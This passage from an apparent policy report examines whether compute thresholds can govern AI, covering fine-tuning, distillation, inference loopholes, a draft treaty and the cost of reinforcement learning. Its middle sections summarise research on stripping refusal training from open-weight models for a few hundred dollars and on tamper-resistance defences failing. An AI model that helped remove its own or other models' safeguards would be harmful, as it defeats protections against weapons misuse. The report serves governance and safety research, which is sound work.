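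Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a little extra time can help defenders, so the disagreement is partly about how much to give up for it. Recent experience in cybersecurity could support either side. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical software flaws that came to light in October and reports of overstretched response teams. He takes the strain as a sign that the system is working. It also suggests that the six months since Mythos Preview had not been enough for defenders to get ahead of the problem.

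One reply is that the leading developers keep improving their models, so when attackers get last year's model, defenders can have this year's, and many more copies of it. This is fairly persuasive for software, where a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it, but much less so for biology. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one.

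Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, particularly if several threats arrive together or a new technique suddenly improves models that are already public. Her argument also covers only misuse. If the danger is that people lose control of the most capable systems, the first such system may be the one that matters, and it will most likely come from a large cluster.

For capabilities that no defence can handle, Pilz and colleagues say governments may have to restrict development itself. Control of large clusters would then slow development as well as provide warning. Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and governments successfully cap every run at 10^25. If software kept improving sixfold a year, developers could reach the capability under the cap in about 15 months. With a cap of 10^24, it would take about 31 months. The delay could be longer if the rules also limited the total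 number of chips a developer could use, because the experiments that improve software take a lot of compute and a cap on single training runs would not restrict most of them.

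## The view that the rules should also count fine-tuning, distillation and inference

Some writers accept that low-compute routes are a problem but would rather fix compute thresholds than abandon them. Lawmakers can rewrite a rule that counts the wrong operations.

### Four loopholes and their repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos made the most detailed attempt at this. They address the EU's AI Act and the since-revoked American executive order, whose threshold survives in state law. They estimate how much training compute a developer can save with each of four techniques, then adjust the threshold to match.

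| Technique | Claimed saving in training compute | Adjusted American threshold (FLOP) | Adjusted EU threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None, but 15% extra compute gives a detectable gain | 10^26, including fine-tuning above 15% | 10^25, already cumulative |
| Model reuse, including distillation | Up to 10 times | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| Model expansion | 20 to 76% | 5 × 10^25, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious | 5 × 10^24, or 2 × 10^24 |
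| Extra inference | About 100 times, or 1,000 to 10,000 times in maths and coding | 10^26, after converting inference into training compute | 10^25, likewise |

If fine-tuning didn't count, a developer could train a model to just below the threshold and call the rest of the training fine-tuning. Counting all fine-tuning would prevent this, and the EU and the American states now do so. Pistillo and Villalobos think that goes too far, because it includes the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences. A developer close to the threshold would then have a reason to do less of this training. Regulators would also have to track many small fine-tuning jobs. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

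They would therefore count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, either in a single round or in total. The figure comes from a scaling law in which prediction error falls in proportion to compute^−0.15. The measured error has a standard deviation of about 1%, so an improvement has to reach about 2% before it is clearly real, which requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute. A model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tuned with another 10% would not be covered by the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, although its total compute is slightly above it.

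This is a reasonable test for disguised retraining but a poor one for danger, since a small change in average error is weak evidence about any particular skill. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved some scores with 0.1 to 1% of the pretraining compute. The EU has the same difficulty in deciding when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the legal duties of a provider. The indicative test, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Yet Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes institutions that used a modest dataset and far less than a third of the compute to quickly change what an open-weight model could do.

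Model reuse covers distillation and two related methods from reinforcement learning, in which a trained agent helps to train a new one. Pistillo and Villalobos would divide the threshold by ten for models made this way, and would also apply the full duties to any student whose teacher was above the ordinary threshold. Otherwise a company could train a large model, never release it, and sell a smaller one distilled from it. Tenfold is a generous estimate of the compute saved. Some of the evidence concerns the student's size rather than its training compute, and in one set of experiments that they plot, the best distilled models saved 60%, a factor of 2.5.

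Model expansion means adding untrained parameters to a trained model and continuing to train, so that the larger model starts with what the smaller one has learned. If this saves a fraction *s* of the compute, an expansion run of (1 − *s*) × 10^26 FLOP matches an ordinary run at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. That is 8 × 10^25 for a saving of 20%, 5 × 10^25 for 50% and 2.4 × 10^25 for 76%. The proposed thresholds of 5 × 10^25 in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU therefore correspond to a saving of about half.

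A developer might want a model that would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train from scratch. If expansion saves 50%, the run takes 6 × 10^25, which is under the present threshold but over the adjusted one. If it saves 76%, the run takes 2.9 × 10^25 and falls under both. The stricter threshold of 2 × 10^25 would cover that run, but it would also cover one that saved only 20% and produced a model equivalent to 2.5 × 10^25 from scratch, a quarter of the level the law is aimed at, so no single threshold suits the whole range of savings. The 76% figure comes from a small image-recognition model, and the same method saved 39% and 60% on two small language models.

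For inference, Pistillo and Villalobos propose a conversion rather than a lower threshold. They start from the inference compute that goes with a model of the most efficient size for its training budget. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP this is about 10^11 FLOP, roughly the cost of one token. Running the model with 10^14 instead is an increase of three orders of magnitude, which they count as two orders of magnitude of training. The model would then be treated as if it had taken 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold. (Their own example goes up to 10^15 and calls that three orders of magnitude, though it is four.)

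The conversion depends heavily on the task. In maths and coding, where they think inference can replace three to four orders of magnitude of training compute, a model trained with as little as 10^22 FLOP might count as a 10^26 FLOP model. They concede that hundreds of models had already exceeded 10^23 FLOP when they wrote, too many for a regulator to follow. To apply the rule, someone would also have to know how long each user runs the model, and it is doubtful that chips or cloud providers could reveal that.

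All the lower thresholds share a practical drawback. The threshold for distilled models, for example, applies only to those models, but a regulator who doesn't yet know how a model was made has to look at everything above the lower figure. Pistillo and Villalobos thought this manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024, but that number was bound to grow. Even at the existing thresholds, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Some people want higher thresholds instead, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's to 10^26.

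### A treaty with its own limit for post-training

Much lower limits make more sense if the aim is to stop AI progress rather than to keep an eye on it. That is the purpose of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty mentioned earlier. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks superintelligent AI built with present methods could cause human extinction. Under the draft:

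- nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP;
- training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who see the code and data and can monitor the run;
- nobody may carry out post-training of more than 10^23 FLOP;
- training below 10^22 FLOP needs no permission.

The draft treaty sets a separate limit for post-training because of the models that already exist. It counts any further training of a model made before the treaty as post-training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of their weights were public. If the treaty counted their past compute, all of them would already exceed the limit, and even a trivial fine-tune would be illegal. If it ignored their past compute and applied only the general limit, anyone could take a model like OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which took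 about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and add nearly 20% more. The separate limit allows about 2%. MIRI's team accepts that nobody can stop people from using published weights, but thinks it is feasible to stop them from making large modifications.

The draft would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Under the team's fairly optimistic assumptions about chip speed, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years for 10^24. At the same rate, they would reach the post-training limit in about ten weeks, so someone could break that limit on unmonitored hardware.

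The main objection is that such low limits would cover a lot of harmless work. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, because that is typical for a model with one billion parameters. The Commission first proposed a lower figure, but raised it after finding that its examples below 10^23 were research models from academic groups and non-profits. MIRI's monitoring would start at 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of that level. The team replies that hobbyists would not reach 10^22 by accident, and the draft allows exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars. The draft would still end the training of most new commercial language models, as intended.

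Other treaty proposals set similar thresholds but impose less drastic limits. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), one would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban it above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and another would set the threshold for an international laboratory at 10^24 FLOP.

The draft is strict, but it does not restrict the routes that need the least compute. The fine-tuning and distillation jobs in the first section both take less than 10^22 FLOP, so neither would need permission. Nor does the draft restrict inference on existing models. According to the draft, once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by being run, governments would also need more intrusive controls on inference, and the treaty has to come before such a model does. That timing was easier to hope for in November 2025 than it is a year later, now that Kimi K3.1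 Pro's weights are public.

Better algorithms would weaken these limits, as they would any fixed cap, so the draft also bans much of the research that produces such algorithms. This ban is probably the draft's most contentious provision. Ruiloba Portilla, who examined the limits during a fellowship with the team, thinks they remain workable but should leave room for gains from inference. He suggests that regulators also consider a model's size, because larger models tend to gain more from long inference on hard tasks.

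### Counting a model's ancestors

A regulator could add up all the compute used to produce a distilled model instead of lowering the threshold for it. The total depends on how far back the count goes. In the earlier distillation example, a teacher with a trillion active parameters generates a billion tokens for a student with 30 billion parameters. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP. Adding the teacher's inference brings the total to 2.2 × 10^21, and adding the teacher's pretraining brings it to just over 10^26, enough to make the student a frontier model under California law.

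The AI Act would use the middle figure, because it counts the compute used to generate synthetic data but has no rule about the teacher's own training. New York's original law took the teacher into account, but only if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. At the price Pistillo and Villalobos use, about $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the job in the example would cost around $2,200. The $5 million minimum would have exempted nearly everyone except large companies. Without any minimum, a $2,200 project would be classified the same way as a $100 million one, although a billion tokens can hardly transfer all of the teacher's knowledge.

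It is also hard to prove which models a new model was built from. Ansari points out that existing regimes rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent way to check whether a developer used distillation or fine-tuning to stay under a threshold. Even an honest company that modifies a model may not know how much compute the original training took, and the EU's guidelines give fixed fallback figures for businesses that can neither find out nor estimate it. A company that had distilled a rival's model without permission would have a strong reason not to disclose it.

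Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add three difficult cases. A training run may fail and restart from an earlier point, and it's unclear whether the lost compute should count. Some future models may keep learning while people use them, which would blur the line between training and inference. A frontier model might also invent a more efficient design for its successor, which then takes too little compute to be covered, even though it benefits greatly from the first model without training on its answers. Lawmakers could settle each case, but states might settle them differently, and developers would have a reason to arrange their training around the rules.

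### Testing the model or regulating the company

If compute is a poor stand-in for capability, regulators could measure capability instead. The AI Act already does this in principle. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold on other grounds. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a similar definition for the United States, based on capabilities relevant to the risks and updated over time.

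California came close to a combined rule in 2024. A draft of SB 1047 covered any model trained with enough compute to be reasonably expected to match a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024 on common benchmarks. This would have accounted for algorithmic improvements automatically. The final version, which the governor vetoed, went back to fixed numbers.

Capability tests can only be run once a model exists, and nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. MIRI's team would prefer limits based on capability but uses compute for this reason. By the time a test gives a worrying result, someone can steal the weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a legal trigger based on dangerous properties would reward developers for not looking for them. These objections are weaker when the test supplements a compute threshold. A test before release could still identify a dangerous distilled model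 that took very little compute, if its developer is willing or required to run the test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. A covered company would be responsible for everything it does at the frontier, including small models, groups of models working together, and the protection of research secrets. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models at coding and maths, almost certainly fell below 10^26 FLOP, but a rule about OpenAI would have applied to it. Legislatures can also follow spending more easily than training methods. California and New York have partly adopted this approach by using a revenue test, but a company is covered only if it has also trained a model above the compute threshold.

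This would fix the thresholds for large developers, which could no longer avoid their duties by moving compute from training to inference. It would do nothing about small developers. Six people made Orca, a student model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, and a criminal group fine-tuning stolen weights will not spend $1 billion a year on research. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately exclude such groups, to spare start-ups and to save regulators' time for the five to ten American companies at the frontier.

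## What fine-tuning open weights costs and what it adds

Someone may fine-tune another developer's weights to stop the model from refusing requests, so that it shares what it already knows, or to make it do something it couldn't do before. Removing refusals takes so little compute that no rule on large clusters could plausibly prevent it. Adding skill is harder, and in the best-documented attempt OpenAI's own engineers added surprisingly little.

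### Removing refusals

In post-training, developers teach chat models to refuse requests for help with things like weapons and hacking. A company that hosts its own model can also filter the model's inputs and outputs. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone running a downloaded model can switch such filters off. Trained refusals are therefore the main safeguard left in open-weight models.

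Removing safeguards from open models has never cost much. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did it to the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 on one GPU (the kind of chip that trains and runs AI models). In 2024, Volkov's *Badllama 3* reported doing it to Llama 3 in minutes. Open models have since become much larger, but the price is still low. In 2026, an independent safety evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 reduced the model's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 5% in about ten hours, for less than $500.

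Somebody has to disable a model's safeguards only once, because other people can copy the altered weights. Casper and colleagues refer to thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically for this purpose.

The reason for the low price is in the training rule from the first section, 6 × active parameters × tokens. Fine-tuning uses the same model as pretraining, so the parameter count cancels:

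fine-tuning compute ÷ pretraining compute = fine-tuning tokens ÷ pretraining tokens

Kimi K2.5 is a further-trained version of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* reports that K2 was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning K2 on 10 million tokens, an illustrative figure, would take 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP, about 1.5 million times less than pretraining. A single H100 could do that much arithmetic in 80 minutes at 40% utilisation.

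Real jobs cost more than this minimum, but at the price used earlier ($100 million for 10^26 FLOP), even $500 buys at most about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. That is 1/200 of the post-training limit in MIRI's draft treaty, the strictest of the proposals described so far.

So few tokens are enough because the model doesn't have to learn anything about the subject. In a 2023 paper, Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Safety training seems to add such a wrapper, and a little more training can remove it.

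### Training models to resist tampering

Developers could respond by making refusals harder to remove. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this. Some simulate a fine-tuning attack during training, so that later fine-tuning works less well on the finished model. Others, known as unlearning, try to erase the dangerous knowledge itself.

Defences against fine-tuning have performed poorly. They are usually measured by how many training steps they withstand, each of which updates the weights once on a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues note that the inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack the same defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

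Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test so far, *TamperBench*. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with special defences. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 for how fully it complied and how specific and convincing it was. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a compliant model that has lost much of its ability is little use to a criminal.

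At least one attack worked on every model, with scores above 0.74 in all 21 cases. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so larger models were not safer. The most resistant defended model lowered the worst attack score by 0.12, but even before any attack it scored only 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended version.

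Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences into three models, and none withstood a full-strength attack. Against a weakened attack, one defence cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. Such defences might still be useful against accidents. Companies that fine-tune a model for ordinary business purposes can unintentionally weaken its refusals, and one of the defended models held up somewhat better under that kind of training.

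Even a large improvement in tamper resistance might not matter much, because attacks cost so little to begin with. Casper and colleagues observe that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence that made an attack a hundred times as expensive would deter some hobbyists, but it would do little to stop a criminal group with a few thousand dollars. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make the work harder.

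### Larger models have more to hide

How much an attacker gains by removing refusals depends on what the model knew in the first place. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to measure this at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. They define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. To estimate it for biology, they multiplied two numbers:

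- the share of dangerous biology questions that the model is willing to answer;
- its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge, on which guessing would score 25%.

They did this for Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Most Llama models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions with safeguards on, and up to 95% with them removed. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. If both answered 95% of the questions, the share answered multiplied by accuracy would be 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. With safeguards on, this product stayed below 0.05 for nearly every model.

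A regulator who tested only the released versions would therefore see roughly the same low risk at every size. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Later in 2025, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

The measure is crude because a model that does well on harmless questions may do worse on dangerous ones, which would make the estimate too high, and because knowing facts about viruses is very different from being able to produce one. Removing safeguards can also make a model's other answers worse. One technique lowered their quality by 10 to 30 percentage points, with less damage to larger models, while another had almost no effect. The direction of the finding is still convincing because larger models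 have more knowledge and lose little of it when their refusals are removed.

This supports the defenders of cluster governance on one point. Anyone can remove refusals cheaply, but almost all of the value to an attacker comes from the pretraining that the developer paid for. As open releases become more capable, the same $500 buys an attacker more.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

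Before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an expert could make the larger one, which has about 120 billion parameters. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker who has good engineers, relevant data and a seven-figure computing budget, but who can't train such a model from scratch. This attacker has far more resources than a hobbyist. At the price used earlier, $1 million would rent about 320 H100s for ninety days.

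The researchers first cut the model's refusal rate to nearly 0% without loss of general ability. They then used OpenAI's reinforcement learning system to train one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. They compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the model.

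Under its safety policy, OpenAI classes a model as "High" risk in biology if it would give novices meaningful help they couldn't otherwise get in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

Training raised the model's scores substantially on many biology tests, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it learned more or searched better. On a set of long questions about biological threats, it went from refusing nearly everything to beating the human experts' score. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training aimed at that weakness. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the trained model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

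The training achieved almost nothing in cybersecurity. The researchers tested the models on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which a player must break into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. The trained model did slightly better than the original on professional-level puzzles, but within the margin of error, and o3 was ahead on every test. On five simulated networks, four of them rated easy, every model including o3 failed completely without hints. OpenAI considered all the models well below High in this area.

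The researchers also gave the models more attempts. In biology, taking the most common of several answers didn't help. In cybersecurity, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws might accept that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed inside a live network probably couldn't.

A plausible explanation for the difference between the two subjects is that the gains in biology came mainly from the model's willingness to answer and from the browser, and neither made much difference in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss hadn't refused the cybersecurity tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already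 trained gpt-oss extensively for this sort of work, and a little more training on hacking puzzles did not fix those habits.

OpenAI was judging its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. But the researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, which worked against the company by making gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Their comparison with o3 is easier to question, because they used limited training data and simple surrounding software, and a more determined attacker might have got further.

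Wallace and colleagues also warn that if each developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, open models can reach the High level without any single comparison showing a large increase.

Something like this has now happened in cybersecurity. Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks, whereas o3 couldn't get through any of OpenAI's easy networks without hints. The tests were different, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. In biology, o3 was already out of date as a benchmark when the gpt-oss study appeared, because OpenAI had begun treating its newer ChatGPT agent as High. The study therefore offers little reassurance about today's open models, but it is still good evidence that, at that budget, fine-tuning helped an attacker less than waiting a year to download a better model.

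### Where dangerous knowledge comes from

If most of the knowledge an attacker gets from a fine-tuned model was there before fine-tuning, a developer might prevent harm by leaving that knowledge out of the pretraining data. Experiments that do this also test whether the knowledge comes from pretraining.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A more careful filter, which used a small model to check suspicious documents, took less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

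The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary one on general tests, but much worse on questions about biological threats, and no better than chance on one form of that test. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, but the filtered models still fell short of the ordinary one. They resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed.

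This is strong evidence that such knowledge comes mainly from pretraining. A small amount of fine-tuning can recover knowledge of material that was in the pretraining data, but an attacker has to supply any material that wasn't and train the model on it.

The teaching still doesn't need a large cluster. The whole attack took 17 hours on two H200s, Nvidia chips similar to the H100 but with more memory. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who could do this could easily train for longer. They think good data may be the real obstacle. The harmless dataset used in the attack and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Nobody yet knows how much dangerous material an attacker would need.

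Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to reducing compute to about 1/30. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because the models of concern are hundreds of times larger. The largest filtered model also needed 13 times as much fine-tuning to recover medical ability as a model that had learned medicine and then gone through unlearning.

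These figures measure how well a model predicts text about a broad subject. Dangerous biology is narrower and overlaps with useful biology, so a filter may work less well there or remove more useful text. Casper and colleagues think the evidence so far favours filters that cover a whole field of science over filters aimed at a niche topic.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without the same reduction. Removing the datasets entirely might have had more effect, because most facts in biology appear in many documents, and a model trained on half of them may still learn nearly all of the facts.

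Filtering also fails when someone gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about biological threats well when given a relevant scientific abstract. Combining the filter with another defence helped, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. An attacker who can find the right documents may need the model less, though it could still save them much of the reading.

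Filtering is harder to apply to cybersecurity, because attacking software takes much the same knowledge as writing and defending it, and developers are unlikely to release a model that can't program. Filtering also does little to prevent bad behaviour that takes no special knowledge, such as abusive language.

Where filtering does work, it gives governments a reason to watch large training runs even though they cannot control fine-tuning. A rule requiring developers to filter their pretraining data would affect everyone who later fine-tuned the resulting models, and would take perhaps 1% more compute. But the rule would have to apply to every developer of capable open weights, because an attacker can choose which model to start from.

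### Reinforcement learning at scale

Fine-tuning can add a great deal of skill when the budget is large enough. Most of the recent examples use reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning uses computation less efficiently than pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns a little from every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and get a single score at the end. The chips are also idle for more of the time. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that developers get 5 to 20% of a chip's full speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35% in pretraining.

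*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports experiments that trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, on maths problems with checkable answers for up to 16,000 GPU-hours each. That is about a hundred chips for a week, which is within reach of a university or a small company. Earlier, shorter trials took 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each, and some designs that worked at that scale became unstable in longer runs. A newcomer would therefore have to pay for failures as well as the final run, unless someone else had published a recipe that worked.

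The clearest recent example with a large model comes from Cursor, which makes programming software. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* explains that the company started from Kimi K2.5's open weights, continued pretraining on data that emphasised code, and then carried out large-scale reinforcement learning in a copy of its own software. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model scored at frontier levels on public software engineering tests. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the model's successor, Composer 2.5, was trained the same way and ranked third on an independent index of coding agents.

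This route took a lot of compute. A Cursor vice president said that only about a quarter of the final model's training compute came from the Kimi base, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as the base model took. If the base took no more than Kimi K2's pretraining, Cursor's share was about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. K2.5 had further training after K2, so the true figure is probably higher.

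The table compares this with the other jobs in this section, using 40% utilisation throughout. OpenAI did not publish the compute it used for gpt-oss, so that row shows how much compute $1 million would buy.

| Work | FLOP added | Compared with the base model's training | H100 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Kimi K2 on 10 million tokens | 1.9 × 10^18 | One part in 1.5 million | 80 minutes |
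| O'Brien and colleagues' attempt to restore filtered knowledge | 1.3 × 10^19 | One part in 1,800 | 9 hours |
| $1 million of further training on gpt-oss | 10^24 | One fifth | 29,000 chip-days |
| Cursor's training of Composer 2 | 9 × 10^24 | Three times | 260,000 chip-days |

Cursor's share of the compute would occupy about 2,900 H100s for ninety days, or nearly 12,000 at the 10% utilisation more typical of reinforcement learning. By this estimate, Composer 2's total compute also exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although Kimi K2's pretraining was well below it.

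Composer 2 is a programming assistant, and nobody has presented it as dangerous, but the way it was trained is relevant to hacking. OpenAI found that gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because it struggled to plan, use tools and persist with a long task, and training like Cursor's aims to improve those abilities. An attacker who did the same amount of reinforcement learning might therefore improve a model's cybersecurity abilities much more than OpenAI's study suggests, but would need thousands of chips.

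The leading companies have used the same method. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement. If that is right, a government that watched only pretraining would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. Watching OpenAI's clusters would have revealed it, since post-training also needed plenty of chips.

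How much a model gains from additional reinforcement learning is uncertain. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord argues that it is a very inefficient way to improve a model. According to Epoch AI's summary, he estimates that a developer needs about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times as much inference. Epoch AI replies that there is little data on this and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Inefficiency would help governments, because anyone seeking a large improvement through reinforcement learning would need many more chips. Falling costs would let smaller groups achieve the same improvement after a few years, as they do with pretraining.

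Those chips don't all have to be in one place, because much of the work in reinforcement learning is inference. A developer can generate attempts at many sites and send the results to a smaller group of chips that updates the weights. A rule that applied only to tightly linked clusters could miss much of a project the size of Cursor's, while a rule on the total number of chips a company controls would be more likely to cover it.

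## How much training compute distillation saves

Distillation requires only a model's answers, so outsiders can use it even on closed models such as Claude, whereas fine-tuning requires a copy of the model's weights. Training a student on a few billion tokens of a teacher's text takes very little compute compared with pretraining, but the student must already be a capable pretrained model. When the student's pretraining is included, distillation probably reduces total compute several-fold for broad ability and by much more for a narrow skill.

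### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed the method at Google to turn large image and speech models into small ones that took less compute to run (*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, 2015). For a photograph of a BMW, an image model might give a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". From these probabilities the student can learn that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot, which it couldn't learn from the correct label alone.

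The model first gives each option *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, then converts the scores into probabilities:

*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is called the temperature and is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the small probabilities larger, so that they have more influence on the student. If *p*ᵢ are the teacher's probabilities and *q*ᵢ the student's, both at the same high temperature, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

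loss = *T*² × (−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ) + λ × (−log *q*_correct)

The first bracketed term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The rest, weighted by a fairly small λ, rewards the student for giving the correct answer a high probability at the normal temperature. Raising the temperature weakens the teacher's influence by a factor of about *T*², so the formula multiplies by *T*² to restore it.

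On a standard test of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another trial, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its general bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned to recognise them only from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

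Companies that sell access to a model usually return only the text. The text shows which tokens the teacher produced but not how likely the alternatives were, so a student trained on it has a loss of −log *q* per token, the same as in pretraining. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this makes the original method impossible for outsiders. He thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for most of what people now call distillation. If the teacher's weights are open, however, anyone who runs it can read all its probabilities.

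The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways to use a stronger model in training. According to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a developer can have the stronger model

- write synthetic data, such as new tasks and their solutions;
- write out its reasoning step by step, for the student to imitate;
- clean existing data by removing duplicates, errors and poor text;
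- grade the student's own attempts during reinforcement learning.

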